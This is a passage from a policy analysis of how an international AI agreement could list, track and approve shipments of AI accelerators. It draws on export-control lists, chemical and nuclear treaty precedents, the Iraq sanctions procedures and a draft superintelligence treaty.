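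BIS tried to deal with this in September 2025 by automatically extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule that November, after a trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Even in force, the rule would probably have missed one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* describes it as a subsidiary of Alibaba, which is not on the Entity List.

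The practical fix is to connect the two kinds of list. Members of an AI agreement could require anyone who sells tier 1 hardware to find out who owns the buyer and who will use the machines, and to record the answers where other members can see them. Members could also share warnings earlier. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed the company, and during that time server makers and used-chip dealers had no official notice of a possible problem. A confidential warning to other sellers, with an expiry date and a chance for the customer to respond, would have covered most of that period. Such warnings would also hurt some innocent companies, so members would need to require evidence for each one.

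### Rented computing power

When a customer rents accelerators in a data centre, they send data and instructions over the internet and receive the results the same way, while the chips stay where they are. Nothing goes through customs, so officers have no customs code to check or shipment to inspect.

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s. A customer who rented 2,048 of these chips would need about 1,360 hours, or 57 days, for the same training run. At two dollars per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used in its estimate, the rent would be about $5.6 million. Buying that many chips at $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, and a smuggler would charge more.

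During those 57 days, checks on the hardware would find nothing wrong. The owner has declared every accelerator, the serial numbers match, and inspectors can count the machines in person. The smuggler's premium might even fall, because a developer that can rent has less reason to smuggle. An analyst could mistake that fall for a general drop in demand for accelerators.

Any goods list has this limit, even with better codes, but the duties can do more. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies about the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese AI models (*News and Updates*), and its November 2026 rule makes some data centres check their customers. An AI agreement could require owners of more than a certain amount of listed hardware to keep records of their large customers and show these records to inspectors. The list would still help to find those owners,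 because it would show which data centres have enough accelerators to matter.

A developer could keep its name out of such records by renting through a company set up for the purpose, or hide its scale by dividing its work among several providers so that each sees only a moderate customer. Training one model across distant data centres is slower, but running a finished model for many users is easy to divide. Members would have to combine different providers' records to notice the division, and ordinary customers would reasonably object to governments knowing so much about their computing. A high threshold would exempt most of them.

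### Chinese accelerators

If only Western suppliers kept the list and it left out Huawei's accelerators, the first effect would be an undercount of a country's computing power. Suppose an agreement allows a country 2 billion TPP, and the list's makers know of 100,000 H100s there, which total about 1.58 billion. If the country also has 60,000 Huawei chips with a TPP of 12,500 each, the true total is 2.33 billion, and the country is well over the limit while appearing to comply.

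If Huawei began to export in volume, buyers abroad would have a lawful alternative to the listed hardware, as Russia had for converters. A data centre operator in Jakarta who found the paperwork for Nvidia's chips too slow could order Huawei's instead. American companies would complain that they were losing customers because of the list, and the US government might then relax it to protect their sales.

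This may take longer than it did with converters. In Russia, Chinese suppliers have replaced Western ones least in integrated circuits, and the best accelerators are among the hardest chips to make. For some years, buyers who want the most powerful hardware may still prefer to smuggle Nvidia's, and a Western list would remain useful against them.

Chinese accelerators have also depended on foreign suppliers. In October 2024 TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo apparently turned up in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied dealing with Huawei. TSMC knew what it was making, so the difficulty was again in knowing who it was for. A Western list could help track high-bandwidth memory shipped to such customers, but this will matter less as Chinese memory makers improve.

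The only lasting fix is for China to report its own accelerators. Its controls on drone parts show that it will sometimes restrict goods under its own law, for its own reasons. But it would have little reason to report Huawei's chips to a group that gave it no information about Nvidia's.

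## Writing the list into an AI agreement

The four partners wrote the CHPL without consulting Russia, but an AI agreement might bind the countries whose purchases the list would track. Those countries would want a say in the list, so it would take longer to write and change. But they could promise to account for hardware that goes missing, and China might report Huawei's accelerators if the United States reported Nvidia's.

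The parties could organise the list in at least three ways:

- **A supplier list.** A few governments whose companies make the hardware decide what goes on it, and buyers have no vote. The CHPL works like this.
- **An agreed annex.** The list is part of the treaty, and every party has a say in each change.
- **A technical body.** The treaty defines the hardware in general terms, and a permanent staff of specialists decides which products fit the definition. Governments can overrule them.

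Governments have tried something like each of these for nuclear, chemical and other sensitive goods.

### Changing the list

The best-known supplier list is the *trigger list* of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments that coordinate their nuclear exports. The group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The list covers goods such as reactors and enrichment centrifuges. Exporting any of them triggers conditions, above all that a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons must open its nuclear sites to international inspectors. Most buyers had no part in writing the list, but they accept the conditions because they want the goods. Suppliers of AI hardware could similarly refuse to sell tier 1 accelerators for any data centre that the buyer has not declared.

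The group changes its lists only by consensus, and each member then has to amend its own export rules. A full review that began in 2010 took three years. That delay may be tolerable for centrifuges, which change slowly, but an accelerator can go from the best on the market to third best in the same time.

The *schedules* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, are an agreed annex. They sort chemicals into three lists. Members must declare certain work with these chemicals and admit inspectors, and for nearly all transfers of a Schedule 1 chemical, both governments must give 30 days' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* lets members change the schedules without a full treaty amendment:

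1. Any member can propose a change. The head of the convention's organisation evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The organisation's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the council is in favour and no member objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved.
4. It takes effect 180 days after the members receive notice of the approval.

An uncontroversial change therefore takes up to a year. If any member objects, the decision passes to the next conference of all members, which can settle it by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

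Nobody changed the schedules for two decades. Then, in March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent that the schedules did not list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals on 16 October 2018, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). The council recommended the change 90 days later, on 14 January 2019, but one member objected.

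The conference adopted it on 27 November 2019, along with a Russian proposal that had also met an objection. China Daily quoted the organisation's head as saying that members had never changed the annex before. The additions took effect in June 2020. Without the objection, they could have taken effect around October 2019, so a single state delayed them by about eight months but could not stop them.

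The delay did limited harm because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, so the Salisbury attack was illegal from the start. An AI agreement could copy this by defining accelerators in its main text and using the list only to name products. A new chip would then be controlled from the day it went on sale, even if the list's keepers took a month to add its part number.

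The UN Security Council could move much faster with its *Goods Review List* for Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the council banned nearly all trade with the country, and later let it sell oil to pay for civilian goods. The list named goods with possible military uses that still needed case-by-case approval. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months* (2001) announced that the council had approved the list in November 2001 but delayed its start by six months, which left time for refinements.

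On 4 December 2002, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1447 (2002)* gave the council 30 days to consider adjustments to the list. The council agreed on them in 26 days, with 13 votes in favour and two abstentions, and they took effect the next morning. The adjustments added satellite-navigation jammers, fast boats and heavy trucks, among other things. The council could act this quickly because only 15 governments had a vote and Iraq was not one of them. It lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after the American-led invasion, so the list was in use for only about a year.

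One of the December changes would suit an AI list very well. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1454 (2002)* required UN officials to work out Iraq's normal civilian use of medicines such as atropine, which treats nerve-agent poisoning. Officials could approve orders up to that amount themselves, and only larger ones went to a committee of governments. A list of AI hardware could treat ordinary network cards in the same way. A data centre might be allowed to buy up to three fast cards for every two accelerators it has declared, and would have to explain any larger order.

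### Approving a shipment

Whoever keeps the list, the parties also have to decide what a seller of listed goods must wait for before a sale can go ahead. Iraq's suppliers waited a long time because, until 2002, any member of the Security Council could hold up a contract indefinitely, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*. Syria's delegate complained of blocking for political reasons and mentioned contracts worth more than $5 billion.

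The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) reproduces the time limits that Resolution 1409 set in May 2002 for handling applications. UN staff had ten working days to register an application. Weapons inspectors then had ten to check it against the list, and if they did nothing, the application counted as approved. If they found a listed item, the supplier had ten days to contest the finding. The committee of governments then had another ten to decide, and the application again counted as approved if the committee did not respond. If nobody asked for more information, even an application for a listed item would get an answer within 40 working days.

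A committee member could still oppose a sale, but could no longer block it by failing to reply. The inspectors, who were technical experts, decided whether an item was on the list, and governments decided only what to do about listed items. That division of work would suit an AI agreement too.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a closer parallel, because Iran agreed to it. The deal created a *procurement channel* for Iran's purchases of nuclear and dual-use goods. Its lists of controlled goods came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the Security Council could adopt later editions. A government that wanted to permit a sale sent a proposal to the council, which passed it to a working group of seven states, including China, Russia, the United States and Iran itself. The group had 20 working days, extendable to 30, to reach a decision by consensus, according to *The JCPOA Procurement Channel*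 by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. Its recommendation took effect after five more working days unless the council passed a resolution to reject it (UN Security Council, 2016).

The channel worked while its members cooperated. In July 2017 the United Nations (2017) reported that a decision took 46 calendar days and that governments had approved 12 of 18 proposals, with three pending and three withdrawn. But the channel handled only about one proposal a month. In the hypothetical hub used earlier, 450 lawful shipments a month name a listed accelerator, and seven governments could not debate each one. Shipments between parties to an AI agreement should go ahead once notice is given, unless someone finds a reason to stop them.

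The United States left the deal in May 2018, and the working group continued without it. Approval then lost much of its value because, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel*, much of the trade that went through the channel would be open to American sanctions. The UN Security Council (2025) reported that the group had met 99 times by 2025 but had no proposals under review.

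An AI agreement could face the same problem. If a Malaysian company followed every rule of the agreement and BIS put it on the Entity List anyway, other companies would see little point in following the rules. The parties should promise not to punish companies for sales that the agreement allows, or at least to show the agreement's officials their evidence before doing so. The United States would dislike this promise and might insist on an exception for national security.

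### Proposals for AI agreements

Researchers have been drafting AI treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical treaties. The most detailed draft so far is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it. A milder agreement could still use its rules for tracking hardware.

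The draft's main unit is the *covered chip cluster*, a set of AI chips with more than 16 times the computing speed or the memory of an H100. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same task. Two servers with eight H100s each are therefore just within the limit, and a third server in the same building would bring them under monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training.

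The memory test catches chips like the H20. Fourteen H20s, at 96 gigabytes each, have slightly more memory than 16 H100s, although they have only about twice the TPP of a single H100. If the limit were based only on computing speed, an owner could have more than 100 H20s before reaching it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four set thresholds: the MIRI draft and three others from 2025, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The table converts operations per second into H100s, counting each H100 as about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

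| Draft | Training banned above | Hardware monitored or licensed above | Hardware banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 16 H100s | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ operations | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

The thresholds for monitoring differ by a factor of about 60. For comparison, the American rule of November 2026 starts at about 758 H100s. Negotiators would argue for a long time about the right number, but they could write a priority list before settling it. The threshold sets how much hardware one site may have without supervision, and the list identifies which products count towards that amount. Those products would be nearly the same whether the threshold was 16 H100s or 1,000.

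None of this gives customs officers a list they could use. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI and leave the exact definition to an annex that is not yet written. They suggest that current AI chips are recognisable by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for matrix multiplication, which fits the tiers proposed earlier.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. A registry shows where chips should be, but if a crate never reaches its registered address, someone still has to recognise it at a border or in a dealer's warehouse. A list would help them recognise it.

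A list also needs no new technology, since serial numbers and shipping notices already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained.

In the MIRI draft, a technical body would run the system under an executive council that at first consists only of the United States and China, either of which could veto the body's decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director could immediately lower the size at which a cluster is covered. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it, so either could undo it by withholding approval. The director would have no such power over the definition of an AI chip. The speed of changes would therefore depend on two governments that distrust each other,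 which is still better than depending on 48.

A better rule would let the technical body add any product that meets the treaty's definition, with immediate effect, and let governments reverse an addition only by a large majority. The United States and China could keep their vetoes over the definition and over the line between tiers. They might accept this because the technical body's staff could not extend the agreement to new kinds of hardware.

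### A shipment that disappears

Suppose 125 servers containing 1,000 Nvidia H200 accelerators arrive in Singapore, bound for a declared data centre across the border in Johor, Malaysia. The servers leave the depot by truck on a Wednesday but never reach the data centre.

| | Supplier list | Agreed annex | Technical body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The buyer, if it is honest | Whoever compares the two governments' declarations | The body, when nobody confirms delivery |
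| Who must answer | The companies involved | Both governments | Singapore, until Malaysia confirms delivery |
| By when | No deadline for governments | 10 days after a request | 36 hours to reply, 5 days to explain |
| What follows | Blacklisting and lost supply | Debate, then perhaps an inspection | An alert, a pause in deliveries, then perhaps an inspection |

With a supplier list, an honest buyer would complain to its insurer and the server maker the same day, but a dishonest one would say nothing, and the loss might be discovered only when American officials visited Johor months later. The officials could ask Singapore and Malaysia for help, but neither country would have promised the suppliers anything. The suppliers' main penalty would be to stop selling to the buyer, and this would have no effect if the buyer no longer existed by then, as might be the case.

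If the parties agreed an annex listing the hardware and copied the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exporting and importing governments would both announce each transfer beforehand. Any party could ask them to explain a mismatch in the figures, and they would have ten days to reply. But if importers declared their hardware only once a year, servers could be missing for most of that year before anyone compared the figures and noticed.

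A technical body could know within days. Under the MIRI draft, it receives 14 days' notice of every transfer, must approve the transfer, and agrees the route and handover with the two governments. The draft's article on transfers sets no deadline for confirming delivery, so the parties should add one, perhaps 48 hours after the delivery is due. In this case the confirmation would be overdue by the weekend. The draft's dispute rules would then require a reply within 36 hours of a complaint and an explanation within five days.

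Singapore would probably say that the trucks had left, and Malaysia that they had never arrived. The simplest rule for the agreement is that the sending country stays responsible until the receiving country confirms delivery. This would give Singapore a good reason to put a seal and a tracker on the next truck. Malaysia could abuse the rule by refusing to confirm a delivery it had received, so inspectors should be free to visit the data centre in Johor to check.

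The first response should accuse nobody. The body could send the 1,000 serial numbers to data centres, repair shops, used-chip dealers and customs services, as police circulate the numbers of stolen cars. If there is no good explanation after five days, it could pause deliveries to the buyer and the freight company. The agreement should reserve sanctions for a government that refuses to answer.

Small automatic steps are more believable than one large penalty, because nobody would start the process of imposing a large penalty over 125 servers. Under the Iran deal, no single permanent member of the Security Council could veto the restoration of all UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany began the dispute process that leads to restoration in January 2020, but three weeks later they extended the talks indefinitely, according to Iran Watch. They did not restore the sanctions until September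 2025.

Speed matters because the servers will soon be very hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. A site with 1,000 H100s needs about one megawatt, and its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. The thieves could also split the accelerators into 112 groups of no more than nine. Nine H200s have slightly less memory than 16 H100s, so each group would be small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft. The draft forbids splitting for that purpose, but an inspector who found one group would need the serial numbers to prove that it was part of a larger set.

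If evidence pointed to a particular building, the parties could demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. The MIRI draft requires access within 24 hours, but only after every member of its executive council agrees, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on that treaty and should have copied this rule too.

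Even so, as of 2025 the chemical treaty's members had never requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a visit that finds nothing would embarrass the government that asked for it. Routine visits to data centres and dealers would probably matter more for missing hardware.

### Objections to a shared list

The parties can publish the list of products, which exporters and banks need to know, and keep the inspection plans secret. Those plans would include the price limits used to flag a shipment, the names of suspicious buyers and the share of lower-tier crates that officers open at random. Smugglers can learn from a public list what officials are watching, but they would learn little from seeing accelerators in tier 1, because accelerators are already under American export controls.

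The registers are more sensitive than the list. In the MIRI draft, they contain the location of every covered cluster, and the technical body passes all its information to the United States and China. Each country would then know where the other's AI data centres are, which would be useful in a war. Satellites already reveal the largest sites, so declaring those would give away less, but governments would resist declaring military sites.

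Suppliers might also use the list for commercial advantage. If every transfer required 14 days' notice, American officials would learn who was buying Huawei's accelerators before the goods arrived, and Chinese officials would learn the same about Nvidia's. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, so Huawei would have reason to worry. The Iraq procedures made the technical details of every application confidential and called for experts from as many parts of the world as possible. An AI agreement could go further by showing governments only the totals for each country, unless a shipment goes missing.

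Suppliers can also make exceptions for buyers they favour. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under heavy American pressure, exempted India from the requirement to open all its nuclear sites to inspection, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors. A group of AI suppliers could do the same for a rich customer in the Gulf. This is a strong argument against a supplier list, and confidentiality would not fix the problem. A technical body that applied one definition to every buyer would be harder to influence, though two governments with vetoes could still protect their own companies.

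China's record with the Nuclear Suppliers Group suggests that it cares more about having a vote on a list than about who wrote it. China joined in 2004, when the group's lists were already decades old, and has since used the consensus rule to keep India out. It may still refuse an AI hardware list that others wrote. It would be much less likely to accept one from a group that excluded it, especially if the list covered Nvidia's chips in China but not in the United States.

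If China still refused, the two sides could keep parallel lists. China could base its list on the export controls it has proposed for 23 AI technologies, which AsiaOne reported in October 2026. Some of these technologies involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Because the draft controls technologies, it may not cover hardware such as Huawei's accelerators. China would have to add a list of hardware, as it did for drone parts.

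Parallel lists would work only if they matched. The two sides could agree on a common minimum, such as any data-centre accelerator with high-bandwidth memory, and each could write it into its own law in its own words. They would exchange counts of what they had made, sold and installed. If American officials noticed that a new Ascend chip was missing from China's list, China would have 30 days to add it or explain why not, and the United States would have to do the same if China found a gap in the American list. This would be clumsier than one list, and each side would suspect the other of leaving things out. But neither would have to accept the other's export controls, so this may be the only version that either government could defend at home.

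Treaties also change more slowly than chips. Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators about once a year, while the chemical treaty's members needed more than 13 months just to agree on their first additions. This objection would rule out a list of named products, but it is much weaker against a general definition, because a faster chip with more memory fits the definition better than its predecessor did.

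A new kind of hardware would be harder to deal with. If someone built a good accelerator without high-bandwidth memory, a definition based on that memory would not cover it. Changing the definition would need the consent of governments that might by then be selling the chip. The treaty should therefore use two tests from the start, as the illustrative tier 2 does, covering any chip with either high-bandwidth memory or a high TPP.
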